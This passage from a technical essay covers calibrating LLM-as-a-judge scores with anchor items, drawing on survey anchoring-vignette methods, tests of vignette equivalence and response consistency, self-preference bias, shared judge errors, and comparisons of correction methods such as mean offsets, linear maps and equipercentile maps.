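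Warning the judge to disregard the history gave mixed results. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. When GPT-4.1 instead checked whether marketing messages followed the rules, a wrong earlier label reduced accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and the warning brought the estimated loss to zero. Leaving the history out of the prompt is safer than relying on a warning.

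These earlier scores were for the text the judge was grading. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested a setup closer to showing the judge an anchor. Its prompts included an answer to a different question and the score GPT-5.4 had given it. The judge then scored four responses to the target question from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted how often the best response got the highest score.

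Over about 1,750 questions, scoring each response with one call gave 71.7% accuracy without an example, 72.4% with a good example and 73.8% with a poor one. Averaging eight calls gave 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a poor one. The example may have made single scores less noisy, which would explain why it added almost nothing once averaging had reduced the noise.

This experiment can't show whether the examples shifted the judge's scale, because if an example lowers all four scores by a point, the same response still wins. The researchers also drew a new example at random for each question, so the judge's severity could have varied between questions without affecting accuracy. That variation would matter to anyone averaging the scores or applying a pass mark.

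When a judge scores an anchor in a separate call, the score reflects the judge's existing thresholds. If the prompt instead presents the anchor as an example with a score of 5, the judge may shift its thresholds to fit that score. If it does, anchor scores collected without the example no longer reflect the thresholds the judge is using.

Evaluators can still include scored examples in the judge's prompt if the examples improve the judge. They need a separate set of items as anchors, which the judge scores with those examples in the prompt.

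### Anchors that don't resemble the targets

A judge may treat an anchor differently from a target because of what it looks like, even when the prompts are identical. Guerra and colleagues took their anchors from the answer options of multiple-choice benchmarks, while their targets were answers of one to three sentences written by language models. Their rubric told judges to ignore style, length and tone, but they cite earlier research in which length influenced LLM judges.

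Suppose a judge adds half a point for longer answers, and all the targets are longer than the anchors. If the judge's scores for the low and high anchors are four points apart, every target comes out 0.125 too high under the error formula from the previous section. The error cancels in a comparison with another judge only if that judge's length bonus is the same fraction of the gap between its own anchor scores.

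A difference in difficulty between anchors and targets changes the spread of the scores. If the low anchors have glaring mistakes and the targets have subtle ones, the judge might score two anchors four points apart when their true difference in quality is 1, but score two targets with the same true difference only two points apart. Targets that truly differ by 0.5 would then score one point apart, and calibrating with the anchors would convert that to 0.25. The evaluator would conclude that the systems were more alike than they are.

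How well judges tell better responses from worse ones varies a lot by task. In the tests of scored examples, GPT-5.4 without an example picked the best of four responses for 87.3% of the safety questions, but for only 34.0% of the questions that required following precise instructions. Anchors built from the safety questions could therefore make the judge look far more discerning than it would be on the instruction-following questions. These figures count correct choices, so they don't measure how far apart the scores were.

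In surveys, the choice of anchor can determine whether correcting self-ratings raises or lowers their correlation with a test. Voňková used three different vignettes, one at a time, to correct self-ratings of cognition from 4,343 people in several European countries, and compared the results with a numeracy test. The levels that the model predicted for the self-ratings and for the test had a correlation of .75 without correction and .54, .72 or .78 with it, depending on the vignette. With a verbal fluency test, all three vignettes raised the correlation, from .50 to between .62 and .74. An evaluator who tries only one set of anchors can't tell whether another set would have given a different answer.

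*Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* cites work by Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk suggesting that vignettes about general health are less likely to violate response consistency than vignettes about specific diseases. For LLM judges, the closest equivalent to general-health vignettes is probably a varied set of ordinary outputs. Zhang and Yang's anchors included 24 natural proposals alongside the clean and flawed ones, so an evaluator can check whether a new judge version treats the natural proposals the same way as the others.

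### When the judge grades its own model family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score outputs from its own model, or a related one, higher than other outputs of equal quality. If the targets come from the judge's model family and the anchors don't, self-preference raises only the targets' scores, and calibrating against the anchors can't correct for it. If two teams each graded their chatbot with a judge from that chatbot's model family, both would get inflated scores, and if the chatbots were equally good, the one with the more inflated score would rank higher.

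Recent evidence suggests that this concern is worth taking seriously but does not provide a standard correction. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite *Preference Leakage* (2025), by Dawei Li and colleagues, among the studies that report judge biases tied to the model that generated a text. They generated their own texts with GPT-5.2 and did not use it as a judge, but one of their eight judges, GPT-4.1, came from the same developer.

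In Guerra and colleagues' study, the four open-weight judges also wrote the target answers, while the anchors came from benchmarks. The researchers repeated their analysis without ratings where the judge and writer belonged to the same family. The direction of each judge's reaction to the other responses stayed the same in all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, though its size sometimes changed. But this check doesn't show whether judges scored their own family's answers higher, because the reaction is the difference between two ratings of the same answer, and a constant bonus for those answers would largely cancel out.

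An evaluator can estimate the bonus by having every judge score outputs from every family. In this invented example, judges A and B belong to the families that wrote the outputs, and judge C belongs to neither:

| | Average for A's family | Average for B's family | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.5 | 6.5 | +1.0 |
| Judge B | 7.0 | 7.2 | −0.2 |
| Judge C | 6.8 | 6.3 | +0.5 |

If C favours neither family and all three judges spread their scores equally, A's family is really half a point better. Judge A then adds 0.5 points for its own family, and judge B adds 0.7. Without C, the evaluator would know only that the two bonuses add up to 1.2. The calculation also can't distinguish favouritism towards a family from a preference for its models' writing style. Either would bias the comparison if it is unrelated to the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

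### How to test response consistency

The disguised-vignette experiment is easier to run on an LLM judge than on a person, because the evaluator can submit the same output under two conditions. The judge scores a set of real outputs with the prompt used for anchors and again with the prompt used for targets, including any history or reference material. Grading each output several times under each prompt averages out the randomness in decoding. A consistent difference between the two sets of scores means the prompts changed how the judge scores, as in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. Using the same prompt for anchors and targets removes this cause, but not differences that come from the anchors' content.

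To test whether judges score anchor items differently from real outputs, evaluators can set aside some real outputs as natural anchors and mix them with the targets. Nothing in the prompt, file name or metadata should mark the anchors as calibration items. This matters most when a judge grades several outputs in one call, because an unusual item can stand out.

Suppose the constructed anchors imply that judge A's scale is $3 + 4q$ and judge B's is $5 + 4q$. Both judges then score the same 50 natural anchors, with A averaging 5.4 and B averaging 6.6. The adjusted averages are $(5.4 - 3)/4 = 0.60$ and $(6.6 - 5)/4 = 0.40$, but they should match because the outputs are the same. If the gap exceeds random error, the scale implied by the constructed anchors is wrong for at least one judge on these outputs. The evaluator can then compare the judges through the natural anchors instead, without knowing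 how good those outputs are.

This test detects differences between judges in how they score constructed anchors and real outputs, but not errors that both judges share. The natural anchors must come from a mix of model families, or self-preference could produce the same differences.

Outputs with verifiable quality can reveal shared errors too. Guerra and colleagues recommend holding out a small set of outputs whose quality is known or has been verified by people, and distrusting the scale if the judge does poorly at separating the good ones from the bad. For code, the evaluator could use programs that pass or fail a thorough set of tests. The evaluator must not use these outputs for calibration, because a scale fitted to them would match them even if it were wrong for everything else. The judge should also see them in exactly the same prompt as the targets, without the test results.

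If the difference between a judge's score and the expected one has a standard deviation of one point, 100 such outputs are enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.2 points, but they can't be used to identify its cause. Like the number of drinks in the Dublin survey, test results cover only part of what is being rated. Passing tests shows that a program works, but not that it is readable, so a judge could score the held-out programs correctly and still judge readability more harshly in real outputs than in anchors.

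## Do all judges see the same quality in an anchor item?

Vignette equivalence fails if one LLM judge detects a false claim in an anchor essay and another doesn't. The two will then score the essay differently even if they use the scale in the same way, and the calibration will wrongly adjust for the difference as if it were a difference in severity.

Survey researchers long checked this assumption by seeing whether respondents ranked the vignettes in the intended order. That catches only large disagreements, because two people can rank three vignettes identically and still disagree about how far apart the vignettes are.

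### Testing the gaps between vignettes

Bago d'Uva and colleagues developed a stricter test. If everyone perceives the same level in each vignette, everyone must also perceive the same distance between any two of them. Their model of the level that respondent $i$ perceives in vignette $j$ is

$$V_{i1} = \alpha_1 + \varepsilon_{i1}, \qquad V_{ij} = \alpha_j + \lambda_j X_i + \varepsilon_{ij} \quad (j \ge 2)$$

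Here $\alpha_j$ is a baseline level, $X_i$ stands for characteristics such as age and education, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The coefficient $\lambda_j$ measures how the perceived distance from the first vignette changes with those characteristics, so every $\lambda_j$ is zero under vignette equivalence. The thresholds can vary with the same characteristics, so a group can rate every vignette more harshly without failing the test.

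The first vignette has no $\lambda$ because it serves as the fixed reference point. If graduates perceive every character as half a unit healthier than other people do, the gaps between characters stay the same, and the ratings look as if only the graduates' thresholds had shifted. The test therefore checks a necessary condition for equivalence but can't detect a shift common to all the vignettes.

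The data came from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing in 2006–07, in which 1,782 people aged 50 or over rated the memory and concentration of three characters. Mary, the mildest case, loses her keys or glasses once a week but finds them within five minutes, while Eve, the most severe, can't concentrate for more than 15 minutes. Another three characters had mobility problems, and the analysis of those used ratings from 1,280 people aged 60 or over.

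Counting ties as correct, 93.4% of people ranked the cognition vignettes in the intended order, and 94.5% did so for mobility. The stricter test still rejected equivalence for both (p < .001 for cognition and p = .001 for mobility). The perceived gaps between the cognition vignettes varied with age, ethnicity, wealth and education. For mobility, education made the clearest difference. These differences could also arise if people used different thresholds for different vignettes, but that would also make the correction unsafe.

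The stricter test of response consistency compared the thresholds from the vignettes with thresholds estimated from nine cognitive tests, a timed eight-foot walk and questions about specific tasks such as climbing stairs. Response consistency failed this test for both areas of health. People under 65 who weren't working, for example, reported more trouble with memory and concentration than their test scores predicted, but they didn't rate the vignettes more harshly. They may have been justifying not having a job, or the tests may have missed real difficulties.

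Correcting the self-ratings with these vignettes also slightly weakened their correlation with the objective measures, from .508 to .459 for cognition and from .421 to .401 for mobility. Bago d'Uva and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are demanding and that a researcher might be content with a correction in the right direction. The vignettes shifted most group differences in the same direction as the objective measures did, but shifted differences by ethnicity in the opposite direction.

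### The same problem in ten countries

*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) examined some of the world's most widely used vignettes, which the World Health Organization had given to nearly 350,000 people in 70 countries. It analyzed data from 52,388 respondents in ten of those countries. For each of eight aspects of health, about a quarter of them rated the vignettes.

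The share of people who ranked all five vignettes correctly, again counting ties as correct, ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility. The gap test rejected equivalence for all eight aspects. A sample this large can make trivial differences statistically significant, so the researchers also looked at the size of the differences. The perceived positions of the pain vignettes often differed between countries by one, two or even three standard deviations of the perception error. Differences between countries were much larger than those between men and women, age groups or levels of education.

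A separate American survey used three vignettes for each of five aspects of health. In it, 91% of people ranked the pain vignettes correctly, but these vignettes also failed the gap test. People with a graduate degree perceived the mildest and most severe cases as 1.09 standard deviations further apart than people with no degree did. The evidence on response consistency was more favorable. For eyesight and mobility, the thresholds from the vignettes and from physical measures were similarly spaced in most countries, although this comparison can't detect a constant shift.

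Respondents can clearly read some of the descriptions differently. One vignette mentions pain from heavy computer use, which may mean little where few people work at computers. Several describe eyesight by whether someone can read a newspaper, although literacy varies enormously between the countries. Correct translation doesn't solve this. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues cite a study in which Vietnamese speakers understood "nursing home" as a luxurious resort.

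They recommend examining individual vignettes, which most studies had analysed only as a set. Ranking errors can show which vignettes to examine first. For self-care, 36% of respondents reversed the third and fourth vignettes, while fewer than 10% reversed any other neighbouring pair. Survey designers should then work with translators and experts on local cultures, interview respondents about what they understood, and change the examples where necessary. Bago d'Uva and colleagues add that designers should replace phrases such as "often makes mistakes" with specific activities and frequencies. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, found that image vignettes appeared to satisfy response consistency better than text, but that different groups still interpreted both kinds differently.

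If equivalence clearly fails, Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues provisionally advise against correcting the ratings. Someone who knows the languages involved can often guess which way raw self-ratings are biased, but the bias left by a faulty correction is much harder to guess. In their own data, the correction did not change how six countries ranked on self-rated eyesight and mobility, and the rankings were far from those based on physical measures both before and after it.

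### Why LLM judges may disagree about an anchor

The most obvious cause is a difference in knowledge or attention. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether seven LLM judges noticed when a small edit made a scientific claim go further than its evidence allowed. Some edits widened the claim, for instance from one population to several. Others made it more definite by removing a "may" or a stated condition. Three people independently confirmed the direction of each edit without knowing which sentence was the original.

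A judge that changes its verdict after every edit would catch all of these, so the researchers also made edits to formatting, register and word order that left the claim intact. They set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of these harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. With these cut-offs, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 56% of the edits that changed the claim and Llama 4 Scout to 9%. An anchor whose only flaw is a missing hedge would therefore look flawed to some judges and acceptable to others. On average, the judges responded to 38% of edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that made it more definite.

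A judge can also notice an error but take off too few marks. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares LLM judges with experts at grading students' mathematical reasoning. In that study, a judge sometimes named the student's key mistake and still gave too high a score. The researchers attribute this less to trouble finding errors than to trouble applying the marking policy. When a judge's explanation names the flaw in an anchor item, reading it can therefore help an evaluator rule out a missed error as the cause of an unusual score.

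Judges may agree about every flaw and still weight the criteria differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites research by Feuer and colleagues in which LLM judges implicitly weighted some quality criteria more than others. Suppose one anchor deserves 9 for accuracy and 3 for style, and another deserves 3 for accuracy and 9 for style. A judge that gives accuracy 80% of the weight scores them 7.8 and 4.2, while a judge that weights the two criteria equally scores both 6. No conversion of the second judge's scale can recover the first judge's order, because it would convert both 6s to the same number.

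Scoring each criterion separately, with its own anchors, is safer than choosing anchors that are equally good on both criteria. Judges would agree on such balanced anchors, because their overall quality is the same whatever the weights, but would still disagree about the targets, which won't be so balanced.

The summary ratings in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* show why the criterion matters. The paper estimated one overall quality for each summary, then measured how far the ratings on each criterion differed from its model's predictions. It counted a case as hard for a panel if this difference was above that panel's overall median. For consistency with the source article, 74.7% of cases were hard for the LLM judges and 50.8% for the human raters. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. Part of this may come from using one quality to represent four criteria, since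 a well-organised summary with invented facts has no single correct level. Whatever the cause, an anchor that people rate consistently may not work for LLMs.

*RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of user memory, used two judges that applied different standards. The Russian judge, POLLUX, was stricter and often marked correct answers as incomplete. The English judge, DeepSeek-R1, was more permissive and accepted 21 wrong answers as correct. These judges could easily disagree about whether a correct but brief anchor should rank above a full but wrong one. The errors were rare, at 5.0% and 6.2% of 1,543 questions, and they don't show whether language caused the difference, because the judges were different models.

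Language could still affect what a judge perceives. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, warns that LLM judges remain sensitive to the language resources available to them. An evaluator could check for this by having the same judge score an anchor in two languages. A bilingual reader would need to interpret any difference in scores, because the translation may be better or worse than the original.

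A judge's training data may also have included an anchor, possibly with its published score. The judge's score might then reflect memorisation and not show how it would rate an unfamiliar text of equal quality. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured this effect for anchor items. Guerra and colleagues took their anchors from public benchmarks, so those anchors carry this risk. Evaluators can reduce the risk by writing new anchors and keeping them private, and can check for the effect by comparing public anchors with new ones built to the same specification. How often a judge recognises its anchors can change between model versions.

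### Finding an anchor that misbehaves

The evaluator can start by having every judge score every anchor several times, then comparing how the judges' average scores rank the anchors. If two judges clearly rank two anchors in opposite orders, they disagree about at least one of those anchors. The absence of such reversals is only weak evidence that the judges agree, as the English data showed.

The next step is to test each anchor for differential item functioning (DIF) by checking whether a judge scores it differently from what that judge's scores on the other anchors would predict. In this invented example, judges A and B spread their scores equally, and B is one point harsher. But B overrates anchor 3, perhaps because B misses a factual error.

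| Anchor | Judge A | Judge B | B minus A | Average of B minus A on the other four | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | +0.6 | −1.0 | +1.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Both judges rank the anchors in the same order, so comparing the rankings reveals no disagreement. Anchor 3 has the largest deviation in the last column. The other anchors deviate only because anchor 3 distorts the average they are compared with, so the evaluator should remove only the anchor with the largest deviation and then repeat the calculation. Without anchor 3, the remaining deviations are all zero.

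Removing the bad anchor also corrects the calibration. With all five anchors, B appears to be 0.68 points harsher than A, so a target that B scores 6 is adjusted to 6.68. With only the four good anchors, the difference is 1 point, and the target's score is correctly adjusted to 7.

Now suppose B overrates all five anchors by one point but perceives the targets correctly:

| Anchor | Judge A | Judge B | B minus A | Deviation |
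|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |

B's severity and its overestimate of the anchors cancel out, so the judges look identical. No anchor stands out, and removing any of them leaves the estimated difference at zero. The target's score therefore stays at 6 when it should be adjusted to 7. The evaluator could discover the error only by comparing the judges on something else, such as the natural anchors described in the previous section.

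Even in the first table, the scores alone don't prove that anchor 3 is faulty. They would be the same if B were 0.6 points more lenient than A, judged anchor 3 correctly and underrated the other four by 1.6. Removing an anchor assumes that most anchors are sound. That is more plausible with twenty anchors than with three, and less plausible if they all come from one writer or contain the same kind of flaw. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues make a similar point about the gap test, which "can diagnose nonequivalence, but cannot cure it". They could have fixed any vignette, and a different choice would have made different vignettes look deviant.

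Sachdeva and Boudol's comparison of human and LLM scales for hate speech has the same limitation. They aligned the two scales on the survey question about sentiment. The other mild questions then had similar spacing on both scales, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale. Aligning the scales on the genocide question would have made the mild questions look displaced instead. Despite these differences, the two scales ordered the comments very similarly (rank correlation of .916).

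Real scores are noisy, so the evaluator must also consider whether a deviation could be due to chance. If each score has a standard deviation of half a point and both judges score every anchor 20 times, a deviation in the first table has a standard error of about 0.18, so a deviation of 1.6 is far too large to be chance. But hardly any anchor will be perfectly equivalent, and with enough gradings even small deviations become statistically significant. A sensible rule therefore also requires deviations to exceed a minimum size, based on how much error the final comparison can tolerate.

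If one judge compresses the scale, subtracting an average would flag good anchors at both ends, so the evaluator should instead check whether each anchor lies on a line fitted through the others. Two or more anchors at each level help distinguish a curved scale from a faulty anchor, because a curve should shift all the anchors at a level rather than just one.

Someone should read an anchor before deleting it. If B missed a factual error in anchor 3, it will probably miss such errors in the targets too. Removing the anchor gives a better estimate of B's severity but does nothing about the errors B misses, so the evaluator should report the removed anchors along with the calibration. If the evaluator removes every anchor the judges disagree about, the judges will seem more interchangeable than they are.

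### Who decides how good an anchor is?

A pass mark or an absolute score requires a known quality level for each anchor. That level usually comes from what the anchor's writer intended, from human ratings or from the consensus of several judges.

An anchor item may not have the quality its writer intended. When Chen and colleagues used a model to generate edits meant to pad sentences without changing their claims, it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators agreed that the strength of the claim had changed in 67.4% of them. Telling the model to stop didn't work, but an automatic check for such phrases reduced the rate to 10.9%. Annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes the claim, so the researchers dropped those edits. Anchor writers could use the same procedure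 and have several people confirm each anchor's intended level before any judge scores it.

The consensus of judges is riskier, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three LLM judges repeated another judge's wrong verdicts on health questions 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. The median of the three repeated 73 of 84 errors that a different judge had made with high confidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* notes that a GPT-based judge may miss errors in GPT-written text because neither model can recognise them. This would inflate scores even without self-preference.

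Human raters can also make the same errors as the judges. Chen and colleagues trained a simple predictor on surface features such as length and punctuation, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. People may have favoured answers for their length or formatting, or the longer, better-formatted answers may have been better. If the voters and the judges both favour longer answers regardless of quality, their agreement will look like evidence of quality.

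In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, published in September 2026, Sunkavalli asks whether an evaluator can measure this overlap. The model assumes that each judge's score combines the output's quality, an error shared by all the judges, and the judge's own random error. A set of reference ratings, which the paper calls an anchor, may contain some of the shared error too. With at least two judges and two reference sets, the variance in quality is

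$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{K P_{12} - M_1 M_2}{K + P_{12} - M_1 - M_2}$$

where $K$ is the covariance between two judges' scores, $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the covariances of the judges' average with each reference set, and $P_{12}$ is the covariance between the reference sets.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the judges' shared error has a variance of 0.5. The first reference set contains none of that error, while the second has a covariance of 0.25 with it. Then $K = 1.5$, $M_1 = 1$, $M_2 = 1.25$ and $P_{12} = 1$, and the formula correctly gives the variance in quality as $0.25/0.25 = 1$. An evaluator who trusted the second set completely would use $M_2$ as the variance in quality and overstate it by 25%.

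The formula can't detect an error that all the judges and reference raters share equally. If they all favor long answers to the same degree, and this adds 0.3 to each of the four covariances, the formula gives 1.3, and the estimated quality includes the preference for length. The second table has a similar problem, because a bias common to everything leaves no differences to measure.

Whole-number ratings make the problem worse, because the calculation depends on how large the shared error is relative to each reference set's own errors, and ratings in ordered categories don't have a known unit. Sunkavalli shows that if judges and reference raters all use such categories, the same data can fit a correlation of .30 or .80 between a reference set's errors and the judges' shared error. Adding more reference sets doesn't help, because each has its own unknown unit. The correlation can still be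 estimated when the judges use categories if at least three reference sets have continuous scores.

Two real panels failed the model's preliminary test. One was three human raters who had scored 431 stories, and the other was six LLMs from different providers that had scored 499 answers to maths and science questions. The model requires all judges to respond equally strongly to quality, but the strength of the LLMs' responses to known quality ranged from 0.324 to 0.870. When Sunkavalli ignored the failed test and used artificial reference sets with built-in correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, the estimates were 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026, the last of which is impossible for a correlation.

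Calibration with anchor items has a further problem, because it normally gives every judge the same rubric. Sunkavalli warns that a shared prompt template can produce an error common to the whole panel, which can't be isolated by comparing the judges with each other, and advises against using the estimator on such panels. Where an absolute level matters, evaluators are better off using anchors with countable faults, such as a summary with a known number of invented facts. Someone still has to decide how much each fault should lower the score before the judges see the anchors.

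## How much error does calibration on anchor items remove?

In Sunkavalli's essay audit, correcting twelve judges with 100 human-scored essays reduced their average error by about 16%, from 191 points to 160 on a 1000-point scale. The gain depends on the judge, the correction and what the scores are for.

How much error calibration removes also depends on whether people have scored the anchors. On the Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 219 points below Llama 3.3 70B. Adding 219 to Sonnet's scores would make the two judges comparable but leave both 30 points above the human graders. Subtracting 219 from Llama's scores would also make them comparable but leave both 189 points below the human graders. Either adjustment works for comparing two chatbots, because the difference between their scores is the same, but applying a pass mark set by people requires anchors with human scores.

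### Six corrections

Let $x$ be the judge's score and $y$ the reference score, which can come from a person or another judge. Bars denote averages over the anchors.

| Correction | How it converts a score | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | $x + (\bar{y} - \bar{x})$ | The judge is equally harsh at every level of quality |
| Linear map | $\alpha + \beta x$ | Harshness changes steadily along the scale |
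| Equipercentile map | Finds the reference score with the same percentile rank as $x$ | Equal ranks on the two scales mean equal quality |
| Isotonic regression | Takes the average reference score of anchors that got $x$, adjusted so that it never falls as $x$ rises | A higher judge score never means lower expected quality |
| Ordinal threshold model | Estimates quality from the judge's thresholds | The chance of each score follows the model's curve |
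| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Fits a map for each rubric but pulls it towards the average map | The judge behaves similarly across rubrics |

All six also need response consistency, since a conversion learned from anchors is useless if the judge treats real outputs differently.

An equipercentile map uses the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchor items, but not which scores belong to the same item. If 30% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 30% of the human scores are 6 or lower, the map converts a judge score of 4 to a 6.

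Isotonic regression does use the pairs. Suppose the anchors that a judge scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 have average human scores of 2.0, 3.5, 3.1 and 4.6. The middle two averages are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and converts judge scores of 2 and 3 to 3.3 (if both have the same number of anchors). *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) applied it to three LLM judges that graded diagnoses more strictly than expert panels did. Calibration removed the average gap between judges and panels, but the top score was still 5, so raising all the other scores squeezed them into a narrower range.

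A hierarchical model helps when a new rubric has few anchors. It treats each rubric's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as draws from distributions shared by all the rubrics. With five anchors, the estimates stay close to the average for the other rubrics, and with hundreds they depend mostly on the rubric's own data.

### The essay trial

Sunkavalli tested three of these corrections after the planned analyses, so the results are exploratory. The test used 200 random splits, each with 400 essays kept out of calibration to measure the judges' errors. Error is the root mean square difference between the judge's score and the human score, which gives large misses extra weight.

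Subtracting a mean offset reduced the average error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The error levels off because more anchors only improve the estimate of the offset. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of $s$ once its true offset is removed, estimating that offset from $n$ anchors gives an error of about $s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$. Setting $s$ to 159.5 reproduces all three results and implies that unlimited anchors would have reduced the error by less than one point more than 100 did.

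The table below compares the corrections with 100 anchors. The last three columns show percentages of all essays, using a pass mark of 600 and scores from Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges.

| Correction | Average error of 12 judges | False fails | False passes | Error in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% | −55 points |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
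| Linear map | 154 | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Equipercentile map | 178 | 14% | 14% | 0 |

Adding a constant offset to Nova Lite's scores cut its wrong pass/fail decisions from 57% of essays to 26%. But false passes rose, because the offset lifts weak essays over the pass mark along with good ones. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

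The equipercentile map had the highest average error, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting. Another possible cause, which more anchors would not fix, is that the map gives the judge's scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. Any correction that does this has an error of $s_y\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, where $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the human scores and $r$ is the correlation. A linear regression has an error of $s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Here $s_y$ is about 180 and $r$ averages .515, so the formulas give 177 and 154, almost exactly matching the trial's results.

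Regression has the smaller error because it moves corrected scores towards the average when the judge's score is a weak predictor of the human score. The corrected scores therefore vary too little, with a standard deviation of about 93 instead of 180. If scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is one human standard deviation above the mean, 16% of essays pass on the human scores but only about 3% pass on the regression scores. The equipercentile map preserves the spread of the human scores, which is why its false fails and false passes balanced.

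Regression can also shrink the difference between two systems. Suppose a judge's scale matches the human one, but half the variance in its scores is noise. The regression slope is then 0.5, and a true one-point gap between two systems' averages shrinks to half a point. Regression therefore suits individual grades, but pass rates and comparisons between systems need a correction that preserves the spread of scores.

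### What remains after calibration

A judge's mean squared error is the square of its average offset plus the variance of its errors around that offset. Subtracting the average offset removes only the first part. Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 243 points and an offset of 189, so a perfect correction would leave $\sqrt{243^2 - 189^2} \approx 153$. Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 183 but an offset of only 30, so it would still have an error of about 181. By this calculation, Sonnet would go from the largest error of the twelve judges to the smallest.

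The remainder includes the human graders' own mistakes, each judge's disagreements with those graders about particular essays, and random variation between gradings. Averaging repeated gradings reduces only the random variation. The trial's scores were already averages of three gradings, and Sunkavalli's variance estimates imply that eliminating the rest of the random variation would lower the error from 160 to about 158.

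Averaging different judges can help more, as long as they don't share errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compared five judges with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. It reports angles between sets of scores, which convert to correlations. For task quality, which has checkable requirements, the correlation with the average of two human raters was about .49 for a single judge, .63 for the average of all five, and .55 for a third human rater. For linguistic acceptability, averaging the judges raised the correlation from .25 to .38, still below the third rater's .43. Extrapolating to unlimited judges of this kind gave only about .40.

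Changing the scale does not fix such disagreements. Converting the judges' scores to match the human distribution moved the angles by at most 0.13 degrees. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 correction methods on five datasets, and the median rank correlation with human scores was .494 both before and after correction.

### When a more flexible correction pays off

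Andrea Morandi's *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* compared a Bayesian linear map with a neural ODE, a small neural network that moves each score along a learned path and can therefore correct a curved scale. The judge was artificial. Morandi took GPT-4's scores for 1,700 answers as the reference and distorted them to create a judge that was about 0.7 points too harsh, compressed the scale, favoured some wordy answers and had a curve that no straight line can fit. The average absolute errors on 200 held-out answers, scored from 1 to 5, were:

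| Correction | 100 anchors | 1,500 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Bayesian linear map | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Neural ODE | 0.340 | 0.320 |

The linear map halved the error, but adding more anchors didn't reduce it further because the map can only fit a straight line. Morandi recommends it for about 100 anchors and the neural ODE for 1,000 or more. At 100 anchors, the linear map also matched the shape of the reference distribution better, with a divergence of 0.031 against 0.058 for the neural ODE (lower is better). That advantage may be luck, since the linear map averaged 0.060 when Morandi repeated the experiment with 50 random draws, and the neural ODE was run only once.

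Real judges are unlikely to improve as much as the artificial judge did. The artificial judge correlated at about .9 with its reference, compared with about .5 for the essay judges, so a far larger share of its error came from scale use. The experiment also used a single rubric, so it could not test the hierarchical model's main advantage.

*CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews and the sentiment of video transcripts by correcting the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer. Its ordinal correction has five parameters, including an offset and a stretch. Starting from parameter values learned on other datasets improved predictions for the Amazon reviews, especially with few labels. For the transcripts, starting from values learned only from Amazon reviews made predictions slightly worse with very few labels but better with 20 to 50.

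With 5 to 100 labels, the five-parameter correction beat eight alternatives in 76 of 80 settings. The most flexible alternative overtook it only at 500 to 2,000 labels. Wang and colleagues estimate the crossover as

$$n^* = \frac{d_u - d_s}{2\delta}$$

where $d_u$ and $d_s$ are the numbers of parameters in the flexible and simple methods, and $\delta$ is the flexible method's advantage in log loss with unlimited labels. For music reviews, $(30 - 5)/(2 \times 0.018)$ is about 700, and the flexible method took a clear lead at 1,000. An evaluator won't know $\delta$ in advance, but the formula shows why a small advantage rarely justifies many more parameters.

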